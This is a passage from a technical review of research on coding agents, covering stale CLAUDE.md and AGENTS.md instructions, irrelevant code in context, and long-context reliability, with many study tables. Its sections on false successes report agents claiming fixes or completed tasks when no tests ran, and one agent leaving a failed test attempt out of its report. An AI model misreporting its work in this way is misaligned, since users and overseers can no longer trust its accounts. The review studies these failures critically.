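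In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one test call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as errors. Haiku used the old path in 38 runs, and in 16 of them it also told the shell to discard error messages. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, its first check of the finished fix tested nothing. This never happened with the corrected line.

Similar false successes occur without stale instructions. *Silent Success* (2026) describes an automated release check that passed a build in 48 seconds, although one part of the check had run neither of its two tests. The run was fast because much of the work never happened, and a fast run looks healthy. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) therefore records an error before the test starts as "unknown" rather than as a pass or a failure. In one of Gao's runs, a small open model broke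 a function that the test runner itself needed. Neither of the two requested test suites reached its tests, but the model still reported the bug as fixed.

A false success can produce a new wrong instruction. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a system that learns instructions from an agent's earlier runs. The system learned to recommend pytest in an environment where pytest wasn't installed, because it counted even failed attempts to run the command as confirmation. It dropped the instruction after the next task, in which the agent investigated and produced an error that the system recognised.

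The pyflow agents still fixed their bugs, and in 76 of the 78 runs that used the old path, they later ran real tests elsewhere. Outdated information does much more damage when an agent doesn't check its work. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had outdated experience of how to use their tools. When an agent made a change the old way and didn't read back the result, 183 of 184 runs failed, but when it did read it back, 94 of 97 succeeded. In 347 of the 348 failed runs in that part of the study, the agent's final reply reported the task as done.

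### How much extra work the agents did

Sonnet used an average of 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale pyflow command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Both figures are averages of the median for each task, and the stale figure was higher in seven of the eight tasks. The analysis was exploratory, not planned as a formal test. The difference was statistically significant on its own, but not after correction for the number of comparisons.

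Token use rose from 152,000 to 195,000 per run, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both figures work out to about 25,000 tokens per call.

Haiku used the old path about as often as Sonnet did, but it averaged fewer calls with the stale command (16.0) than with the corrected one (18.2). Its runs varied so much that the estimated effect of the stale line ranged from 18 fewer calls to 9 more, depending on the task. The study therefore can't show whether the stale line made Haiku use more calls.

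In aghub, the stale line pointed to the wrong folder. It added about two calls for both models when the bug report described only the general area, and almost none when the report named the function, because the agent then knew what to search for.

Even a close look at the finished code might not reveal a stale instruction. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same patch, whichever version of the instruction file they had.

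### Recovery without repair

Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, meaning they went on to run real tests or work in the current folder. They usually recovered by searching the repository, and the median recovery took two calls.

The agents seldom told the user that an instruction was out of date. Only 21 of the 133 final replies identified the outdated path or layout, and 17 of those came from Sonnet in pyflow runs where the bug report named the faulty function. In these runs, Sonnet usually encountered the bad command while checking its fix, just before it wrote the reply. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet encountered the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a similar case in another project, where a test attempt failed before any tests ran. The agent reported the results of the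 later, successful attempt and left out the failure.

No agent edited an instruction file or suggested correcting the stale line in any of the 732 runs. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md, often adding that it had left the file alone because it wasn't part of the bug. Leaving the file alone is defensible, since the task was to fix a bug and many users would not want an agent to rewrite its own instructions unasked. But the next session starts with the same wrong line, and in most cases the agent hasn't told the maintainer about it.

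### Correcting a line or deleting it

Correcting the line stopped agents from using the old path in all three projects. Deleting it worked almost as well for the pyflow command, where agents still tried the old folder in only 1 of 80 runs. But in aghub, agents went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, even though no instruction file mentioned it any more. In all 20, the agent had been given a vague bug report. The agents had guessed from the structure of the code that one of its main packages would contain an `agents` folder, as it had before the move.

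Deleting the stale command also didn't save Sonnet any work in pyflow. It averaged 7.8 calls with or without the command, since without one it had to find its own way to run the tests. Sonnet's averages in aghub followed the same pattern, with 7.9 calls for the stale line, 7.8 with the line removed and 6.8 with it corrected. Haiku's averages didn't follow this pattern, with 10.5 calls when the line was removed and 11.2 when it was corrected. None of these aghub differences were distinguishable from chance.

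Replacing wrong information works better than just deleting it, as with the coding standards that Mohammadi and colleagues tested. Deletion makes more sense when nobody knows the right answer, or when agents can easily find it themselves.

### How the cost adds up

Mehtiyev and colleagues describe a stale line as a debt. The principal is the edit that would fix the line, and the interest is the extra work in each session that uses it. Over a given period, the interest is

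extra calls = N × q × c

where N is the number of sessions, q is the share of them that reach the line, and c is the number of extra calls each time. Suppose a team runs 1,000 sessions in three months. The values of q below are invented, while c is the study's rough estimate of two calls.

| Stale line | q | c | Extra calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command that checks most fixes | 60% | 2 | 1,200 |
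| Procedure for adding a rare component | 2% | 2 | 40 |
| Location of code that no task needs | 0% | – | 0 |

Correcting the test command takes a one-line edit. Left uncorrected, it would add about 30 million tokens at 25,000 tokens per call, though most of them would probably be cached and therefore cheap.

The study measured c but not q, the share of sessions that reach a line. Its 78 of 80 runs can't be used to estimate q, because the researchers chose tasks that needed those tests. The value of c is also uncertain because it comes mainly from one model working on small bugs. Still, q can vary far more between lines than c does, so a maintainer with little time should start with the commands that nearly every task uses. The formula leaves out the more serious risk that an agent will take an empty test run as proof and deliver a fix that doesn't work.

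### Temporal's migration

In *Using coding agents on a migration*, Oh and Ortman (2026) describe how their company, Temporal, moved its cloud service's usage and billing data to a different database, with a lot of help from coding agents. The migration made an instruction file elsewhere in the codebase obsolete. The file guides agents through adding a new kind of usage record, but some of the files it lists for editing are gone, and a data structure it describes is now a function. Its final steps are for building and testing code that the engineers have removed.

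The file combines an outdated procedure with an outdated test command, the two types of line that agents followed in the 732-run study. Oh and Ortman expect an agent that uses it to fail, waste some time and then work around the problem. They don't report a case of this, so their account shows how a file goes stale but not how that affects an agent's work.

Another instruction file from the same migration was handled better. Usage totals for the largest customers had come out negative because the sums were too big for the number type that stored them. The engineers fixed the bug. In a short file, they told agents to convert the values to a larger type before adding them, and named the test that enforced this rule. About a month later, a database change made the conversion unnecessary, and a colleague deleted the file and the test. The colleague could see that the rule had expired because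 the conversion was no longer in the code.

The engineers had first put that rule in the instruction file at the root of the repository. A reviewer had them move it to the folder it applied to, so that it would use context only in sessions involving that folder. This also limits how many sessions a stale rule can affect.

The file about usage records was still wrong when Oh and Ortman published their account in September 2026. Parts of the procedure it describes no longer exist, so changing a path would not be enough to correct it. Someone who knows the new design would have to rewrite the steps.

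## Does irrelevant material do harm when it is not misleading?

The outdated line in cog did not divert any agent, because no fix needed the file it named. Much of the other text in a coding agent's context window is correct but just as unnecessary. Experiments usually find that such text makes a run longer or more expensive, but the evidence that it makes the agent fail is much weaker.

Unneeded text can be padding, which has nothing to do with the task, or related code, which comes from the same part of the project and may look like what the agent needs. It can also be redundant guidance, which gives the agent accurate information it could have found itself or tells it to do what it would have done anyway. All three take up some of the model's attention, and related code should take up more than padding because it resembles the code the agent is looking for. Redundant guidance also gives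 the agent more to do.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

The early evidence comes from school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school problems. A made-up example is a question about how many pencils Maria has left that also gives her brother's age. Accuracy dropped sharply, even with the best prompting techniques of the time. It recovered somewhat when the researchers sampled several solutions and took the most common answer, or told the model to ignore irrelevant information.

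Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, controlled the distraction more precisely by generating each problem from a graph of quantities and adding distractors to that graph. The distractors affected both which steps the models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, including on problems unlike those in the training set.

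Both studies predate the models in current coding agents, so they can't show how often today's models would make mistakes because of such a sentence. An arithmetic problem is also an unusual setting, because its author normally includes a number for a reason. Most files in a repository are irrelevant to any given task, and an agent doesn't have to open them.

### Padding the agent can skip, and padding it can't

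Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether the location of irrelevant material matters by adding it either as separate documents or as extra code inside the files that the agents had to edit. The agents had to move two applications to a new version of Pydantic, and a run succeeded only if all 79 tests passed. In one condition, the researchers also renamed the library so that the models could rely less on memory.

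| Repository | Claude Code: successful runs | Codex: successful runs | Claude Code: median bytes read | Codex: median bytes read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No padding | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 35,497 | 104,551 |
| Separate documents | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 21,214 | 50,992 |
| Code inside required files | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 24,200 | 152,270 |
| Code inside required files, library renamed | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 8,843 | 151,173 |

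The separate documents did no visible harm, but padding inside required files was associated with more failures. Claude Code read less in the padded files than in the unpadded repository and still failed more often, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

Mohammadi and colleagues rightly label these results exploratory. Across both agents, 4 of 6 runs succeeded without padding, and 3 of 12 succeeded with padding in required files. If padding had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in seven.

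Other runs in the same paper weaken the case further. In a separate batch of six unpadded and six padded runs, none succeeded, but all twelve came within one or two tests of a full pass. Success on this task can therefore depend on a single detail that has little to do with padding. In the six runs where Codex succeeded only twice, it could split the work among subagents. When one agent did everything in the same padded files, Codex succeeded in 3 of 3 runs, although it read a median of 501,605 bytes. Dividing closely connected work may have done more damage than the padding.

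The effect on effort is clearer. Mohammadi and colleagues later compared padded and unpadded repositories, with twenty runs of each. If one run is picked at random from each group, the padded run shows more agent activity 86% to 95% of the time, depending on which activity is counted. This is expected, since the padding tripled the material the agent had to work through.

### How much of a file an edit needs

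Even without deliberate padding, a source file usually contains a lot of code that a particular fix doesn't need. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) measured the effect of removing that code. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects where a fix succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Sam-Bodden tested 70 of the 71 issues whose reference fix changes at least two files, excluding one that failed its own tests even with the reference fix.

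The study tested only editing code, which is a separate problem from finding it. An oracle used the known correct fix to choose which files the model received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to write its fix in a single reply, without opening other files or running anything. It could retry up to twice, but only if its edits didn't match the text of the files.

| What the model received | Issues resolved | Average context, tokens | Context tokens per resolved issue |
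|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole files | 19 of 70 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| The code to be edited, with an outline of the rest | 23 of 70 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| The code to be edited, with the rest deleted | 25 of 70 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The last column is the number of tokens spent on all 70 issues divided by the number resolved. Deleting the rest of the files removed 73% of the text, and the model resolved at least as many issues without it. Adding an outline of the deleted code made no detectable difference, although Sam-Bodden had predicted it would help.

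The surplus code was expensive and unnecessary, but the difference between 25 and 19 resolved issues can't show that it misled the model or otherwise did harm. The shortened files resolved seven issues that the whole files didn't, and the whole files resolved one that the shortened files didn't, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.07). The comparison also favours the shortened files, because they keep the code around each correct edit in full and cut the rest, which reveals roughly where the changes belong. When Sam-Bodden ran the shortest version again with identical prompts, it resolved 23 issues instead of 25, and six issues changed outcome.

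Condensing the code to be edited can remove details the model needs. Sam-Bodden took 15 classes from three Python projects and wrote three questions about the behaviour of each, based on its tests. Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of the 45 questions correctly from the source code, 6 from a list of function signatures with their documentation, and only 4 from a prose summary. It made no difference whether Sonnet or a small three-billion-parameter model had written the summary. A short context works if it leaves out only code the model doesn't need, and here only the oracle made that code easy to identify.

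### What agents open and what they use

Without an oracle, agents open a lot of code they don't need and miss some of the code they do need. *ContextBench* (2026) measured both problems. For each of 1,136 issues from 66 repositories, expert developers marked as small a selection as they could of the code needed to resolve it. Each agent had to list the code it had used before submitting a fix. The table shows the results for four models in the same simple harness, on a subset of 500 issues.

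| Model | Needed lines that the agent listed | Listed lines that were needed | Needed code opened but not listed | Issues resolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

*ContextBench* interprets the fourth column as a gap between finding code and using it. If an agent opens 100 needed lines and lists 80, the gap is 20%. But the agent writes the list itself when asked, and it may leave out a function it relied on or include one that had no influence on the fix. A model that gives long lists will also tend to show a smaller gap, whatever it used.

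Unneeded code doesn't seem to have hurt these models much, and missing a needed function looks like the greater danger. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 listed the highest proportions of unneeded code and resolved the most issues, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most selective lists and resolved the fewest. The pattern was the same when *ContextBench* ran GPT-5 in five harnesses. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, had the lowest share of needed lines, at 19.5%, and the highest success rate, at 51.2%. Four models and five harnesses are too few to separate the effect of unneeded code from the other differences between them, but if it did serious harm, one would expect the opposite ordering.

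One of the benchmark's cases shows how an agent can miss something while reading relevant code. An agent in the OpenHands harness had to fix Django's handling of time zones across several databases. It searched for a function that only the MySQL code uses, and the results kept its attention on MySQL. It fixed only the MySQL code and never inspected the corresponding SQLite and Oracle code, although it had listed both directories and reproduced the bug in SQLite.

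The choice of files also matters when a harness supplies them in advance. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) started agents on 45 tasks with either files found by a search or random files that the task didn't need. Agents given the search results identified the relevant files more accurately and explored less afterwards. This was a pilot with one run per task, and because it compares search results with random files, it doesn't show that random files were worse than starting with no files.

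*SWE Context Bench* (2026) examined a similar question about an agent's earlier work, using 376 tasks related to ones in a larger set of 1,100. Short summaries of the right earlier task gave the highest success rate. When agents chose which earlier work to retrieve, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material could lower performance. An old transcript is closer to a distractor than to padding, since it comes from the same kind of work and may suggest a plan that doesn't fit the new task.

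### When the agent has to read more

Benchmark issues may understate the problem because many of them need so little reading. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues that it resolved, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*. They rewrote the repositories so that agents would have to read more, while the programs behaved as before and the issues stayed the same. They made three changes:

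- The files to be fixed no longer import other code directly. Each import passes through a chain of four intermediate files.
- The file to be fixed has a new name, and a folder with the old name forwards to it. Nearby are fake files that closely resemble the real one but differ in details.
- Constants that used to be in the code are now in separate data files.

Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files opened per issue rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the fewest percentage points (75.2% to 63.2%), and Qwen3-Coder-Next lost the most (69.2% to 42.6%). GPT-4.1 had the largest relative drop, with its success rate falling by more than half (38.4% to 18.2%).

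Li and colleagues present this as a test of reasoning across files, and it is weaker evidence about irrelevant material than it appears from the numbers. Much of the extra reading was necessary, because an agent has to read the intermediate files to tell what the code imports. The fake files were designed to mislead, but they can't account for the whole decline, because each of the three changes lowered success on its own and only one involved fake files.

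Li and colleagues also turned the altered repositories into new tasks, such as restoring a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 opened more files before their first edit than they had on the original issues, and after a search, they were more likely to search again than to edit the code. When the prompt included a short description of how the repository had been rearranged, GPT-5's success at restoring missing links rose from 11% to 82%. Part of that gain came from being told the new structure. But the agents could have worked it out from files they could open, so their difficulty lay partly in making sense of what they read.

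### Correct instruction files

Instruction files are meant to spare agents some of this exploration. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether they do. The researchers gave four agents 300 issues from popular Python projects that had no instruction files, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted each task once without a file, once with a file its own model had generated and, where one existed, once with the developers' file. The agents were Codex running GPT-5.2, Codex running GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code running a 30-billion-parameter model.

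| Tasks | Author of the file | Change in success rate | p-value | Extra steps per task | Extra cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Popular projects | Model | −0.5% | 0.87 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Lesser-known projects | Model | −2.0% | 0.37 | 3.9 | 23% |
| Lesser-known projects | Developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | 3.3 | 19% |

All changes are relative to runs without a file, averaged over the four agents. None of the changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

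The developers' files averaged only 641 words, so most of the extra cost must come from how the agents responded to them. The agents ran more tests, searched more, read more files and used the tools that the developers' files recommended. For example, they ran `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files.

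Descriptions of the project's layout did not help. Agents took about as many steps to reach the first file that needed changing with an instruction file as without one, except for GPT-5.1 mini, which took longer with one. It ran commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put it in the context.

Instruction files can still be useful despite these results. The tests check whether the program works, and a rule about naming or formatting can help without changing the test results. Extra testing may also be worthwhile. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the rest of the repository.

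Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The agents attempted each task, drawn from three Python projects, three times per condition. They worked without guidance, with the project's full instruction file in the prompt, or with reference pages they could open when needed.

| Guidance | Claude Code: successful runs | Codex: successful runs |
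|---|---:|---:|
| None | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| Full instruction file | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Reference pages on demand | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

The rates are nearly equal, but the study is small, with 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. On most tasks, agents either always passed or always failed, whatever guidance they had, which left few tasks that could show a difference. In Khatri's simulation, a study of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

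Khatri's analysis of the failures is more persuasive than the totals. In the runs that came closest to passing, the agents mostly knew enough about the project but made a poor design choice or a coding error. For example, one task required a program to refresh its login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. A correct description of the repository wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

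### Do correct files save time?

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that instruction files made an agent faster. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 code changes that developers had accepted in ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 seconds to 70 and median output fell from 2,925 tokens to 2,440, while median input stayed about the same.

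Khatri suggests that Lulla's and Gloaguen's results may differ because the studies tested different agents, and describes Gloaguen's as a study of Claude models. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of Lulla's model. Its average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files, though the margins of error were wide.

The tasks and files are a more likely explanation. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, and only instruction files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose. They suspect that the files reduced how much the agent explored, which would matter most in short tasks, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no such reduction. Lulla and colleagues also didn't test whether the code worked. They inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt, so some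 of the faster runs could have been less thorough.

The content of an instruction file may matter more than its presence. The file for opshin, a compiler that is one of Khatri's projects, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per task and took 2,689 seconds. With it, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times and took 2,066 seconds. This comes from only five tasks and an analysis Khatri hadn't planned in advance, but there is a simple explanation, which is that the warning told the agent something it would otherwise have had to learn by waiting. In the firebase project, where the tests are fast and there is little to warn about, Claude Code took about 82 seconds longer with guidance than without it.

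## Does a long context make a model less reliable by itself?

Unneeded text also makes the context longer, and the added length might do harm even if none of the text is wrong or resembles what the task needs. Researchers test this by adding filler while keeping the question and the information needed to answer it the same. Small models from 2024 do worse even when the filler is blank space. In stronger models, the drop in performance depends much more on the task than on the number of tokens, and on some tasks performance doesn't drop.

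### How length could dilute attention

Because attention weights add up to 1, every token added to the context takes a share. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 and each of N irrelevant tokens scores 0. By the softmax formula, the weight of the relevant token is

e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + N)

where e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

| Irrelevant tokens (N) | Weight of the relevant token |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
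| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

To keep the weight at 0.96, the gap in scores would have to grow by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in N, reaching about 17 at one million tokens. A distractor lowers the weight far more than ordinary filler does. One token with a score of 9 adds e⁹ to the denominator, about as much as 8,100 irrelevant tokens.

This calculation shows how length could matter, but not how much it does in real models, which may not follow it. Irrelevant tokens don't all get the same score, and training may push most of their scores far below the relevant token's. A model also has many heads in many layers, and one head that picks out the right token may be enough. Even a small weight on that token can carry the information, because the values of thousands of unrelated tokens may largely cancel out, and later layers can amplify what remains. A model that reasons before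 it answers can also write down the fact it needs, which puts a fresh copy close to the answer.

### Position in the context

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information well when it was near the beginning or end of a long context, and poorly when it was in the middle. A graph of performance against position is U-shaped.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U shape comes from the design of transformers and exists before any training. One cause is causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token contributes to every later vector while the last contributes only to its own. The other cause is the residual connection, which adds each layer's result to a token's existing vector and so preserves the last token's own information.

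An example with four tokens and two layers shows both effects. In this example, each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The model predicts the next token from the final vector of token 4, and the table gives each token's share of that vector.

| How each layer updates a vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
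| Half attention, half existing vector | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

After one layer, token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. The second layer averages these four vectors, so token 1's share in the first row is (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ÷ 4. In the second row, the residual connection raises the last token's share, which leaves the middle tokens with the lowest shares.

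More layers make the dip deeper. Chowdhury calculates that the influence of the middle is on the order of 1/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers. For ten layers, that is 1 in 362,880. Trained models with dozens of layers use text from the middle, so training must overcome most of this handicap. Chowdhury presents the result as a baseline and doesn't claim that the bias can't be overcome.

The way a model encodes word order also affects which parts of the context it favours. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that common encodings make attention within a layer fade with distance, which favours recent text, while causal masking increases the importance of early text from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines masking, residual connections and position encoding in one theoretical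 model and finds broad, often U-shaped profiles of influence across the context.

In a coding session, the instruction file is near the start of the context and the latest tool output is at the end. The source files that the agent read a while ago are in the middle, which the model uses least reliably if the U shape persists after training. Whether it persists seems to depend on the task.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

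Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models released by July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models work better with less text, but it published the code to repeat the tests.

In the main test, Chroma hid one sentence in a long text made up of essays or research papers, then asked a question that could be answered only from that sentence. One question was about the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the hidden sentence was to write every week. Chroma wrote eight versions of each hidden sentence, some worded much like the question and others less directly related to it. It also varied the length of the text and put the sentence in 11 different positions.

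With short inputs, the better models answered well even when the wording was indirect. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for indirect wording. Coding tasks also vary in how directly they point to the relevant code. An agent asked to find `retry_payment` can search for that exact name, but an agent asked why some customers pay twice may need a function whose name mentions neither payments nor retries.

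Position made no notable difference in this test, contrary to the U-shaped pattern.

Chroma then added distractors to the text. One was advice from the right classmate that the speaker said he or she no longer believed, so it was stale and clearly labeled as such. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models often replied that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

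The type of filler also affected performance, and nobody has explained why. Models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left the essays and papers intact, although one would expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma also cites Latent List, a 2024 test in which a model must track a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Adding operations that cancelled each other out hurt performance more than adding `print` statements, although neither changed the answer.

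For a more realistic test, Chroma used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Letting models reason first improved their answers with both versions, but they still did better with the short one. Because the short version also removed the distractors and the need to search, this comparison shows the effect of an unfiltered history, not of length alone.

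The last test asked models to copy a text exactly. The text repeated one word, such as "apple", between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word, such as "apples", among them. Every model copied less accurately as the text grew. Some put the odd word in the wrong place, some repeated the common word until they reached the output limit, and some produced unrelated text. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. Position did matter in this test, as models placed the odd word most accurately when it came early.

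The copying test measures long output as much as long input. A model that copies 10,000 words has 400 times as many chances to make a mistake as one that copies 25, and each mistake becomes part of its context. Chroma also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum for this test.

Longer inputs made models less accurate in all these tests. That is good evidence about models of that generation answering in a single reply, but a coding agent can search for a string or reopen a file, which these models could not do.

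### Length without distraction

The simplest explanation for a model failing on a long input is that it didn't find the information. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and accepted only an exact match.

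When filler lengthened the inputs to 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler. But its accuracy at solving the problems dropped by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues then removed the distraction step by step, first by replacing the filler essays with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and another small model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7 points on each of four tasks. In one example, a problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that x2 is 100, then concluded a few lines later that it couldn't solve the problem without the value of x2. When the researchers moved the information to the end of the prompt, right before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

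In the last step, they masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it at all.

| Model | Task | Score without filler | Change, 7,500 masked tokens | Change, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | −35.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama | School mathematics | 86.1 | −3.3 | −19.6 |
| Llama | Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | −15.9 | −21.1 |
| Llama | Writing code | 57.3 | −22.0 | −50.0 |
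| Mistral | Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 66.0 | −11.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral | School mathematics | 64.5 | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| Mistral | Multiple-choice questions | 53.8 | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| Mistral | Writing code | 34.8 | −8.5 | −7.9 |

Diluted attention can't explain these losses. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so the softmax covers the same tokens as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the information and the question has changed. Du and colleagues link the losses to a bias in how models learn positions during training. If they are right, better training on long texts could reduce the problem without changing the attention mechanism.

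Larger commercial models lost less. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in mathematics and 3.1 in writing code, while Gemini gained 6.2 in mathematics and lost 1.8 in code. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions but only 6.0 in mathematics. A difference that large suggests a problem specific to that model on those questions rather than a general effect of length.

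The study doesn't fully rule out failed retrieval as a cause. A model that can recite a problem when asked may still overlook part of it while solving it, and the researchers tested recitation only on the two small models. But a further experiment supports their conclusion. They had Mistral write out the relevant information from a prompt with 26,250 tokens of filler, then solve the math problem from that extract alone. Its score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without filler. Mistral could therefore extract what it needed from the long prompt, but it did much worse when it had to solve the problem within that prompt.

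### A fact far from the edit

Mohammadi and colleagues ran a similar test with coding tasks and found no effect. They put a required value in the prompt, followed it with filler, and then gave the instruction that used the value. Claude Sonnet, working as an agent with tools, solved 24 of 24 tasks at every distance between the value and the instruction, up to 128,000 characters. Without the value, it solved none. DeepSeek and Qwen models without tools also solved every task, at distances up to 200,000 characters.

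At about four characters per token, these distances are only around 32,000 and 50,000 tokens. Llama's and Mistral's performance dropped sharply at comparable lengths, but results at these lengths don't show what happens in a context of several hundred thousand tokens.

A second experiment tested whether an agent keeps following rules it has read once. The agent read a document containing sixteen engineering rules, then received up to 96 unrelated programming tasks. Each task appeared only after the agent had finished the previous one, so it couldn't do them all right after reading the rules. In seven runs, the longest of which reached about 140,000 tokens, the agent followed every rule in every task and never reopened the document.

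The agent's own code may partly explain the retention result. After the first task, the context contained a solution that followed the rules, and by the ninetieth it contained 89 such solutions. The agent could have copied these examples without using the original document, much as agents copy existing endpoints. Earlier code in real projects helps in the same way, as long as it is correct.

All these scores are perfect, so the experiments rule out a large effect of distance but not a small one. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried a harder version that required arithmetic with the supplied value. Qwen's success rate fell to between 8% and 19%. It did not decline steadily with distance and was highest at 32,000 characters, but a decline would also be hard to see at such low rates.

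Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with Du and colleagues' results. Using a single value that the instruction refers to directly is about as easy as a long-context task can be, whereas a mathematics problem makes the model combine several statements. The strength of the model also matters. Adding three of fifty numbers is easy too, but Llama lost 50 points on it with masked filler, while GPT-4o lost none with spaces.

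### Long-context scores of newer models

Developers now test their models on inputs far longer than these. In GraphWalks, the prompt describes a network of points with meaningless names, connected by arrows, and the model has to explore it step by step from a given point. Each step depends on entries scattered through the prompt, so finding one passage isn't enough. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that on inputs between 256,000 and one million tokens, Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4%.

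All three models date from 2026, so a large window still doesn't guarantee that a model can use everything in it. But the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length. As Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks prompt also describes a larger network, which makes the task harder.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a programming test, ProgramBench. The agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database system SQLite. Anthropic scored 166 tasks by the share of hidden tests that the new code passed. Each agent worked in five episodes, keeping its code from one episode to the next but starting each with a fresh context of up to one million tokens.

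| Model | After the first episode | After the fifth episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |

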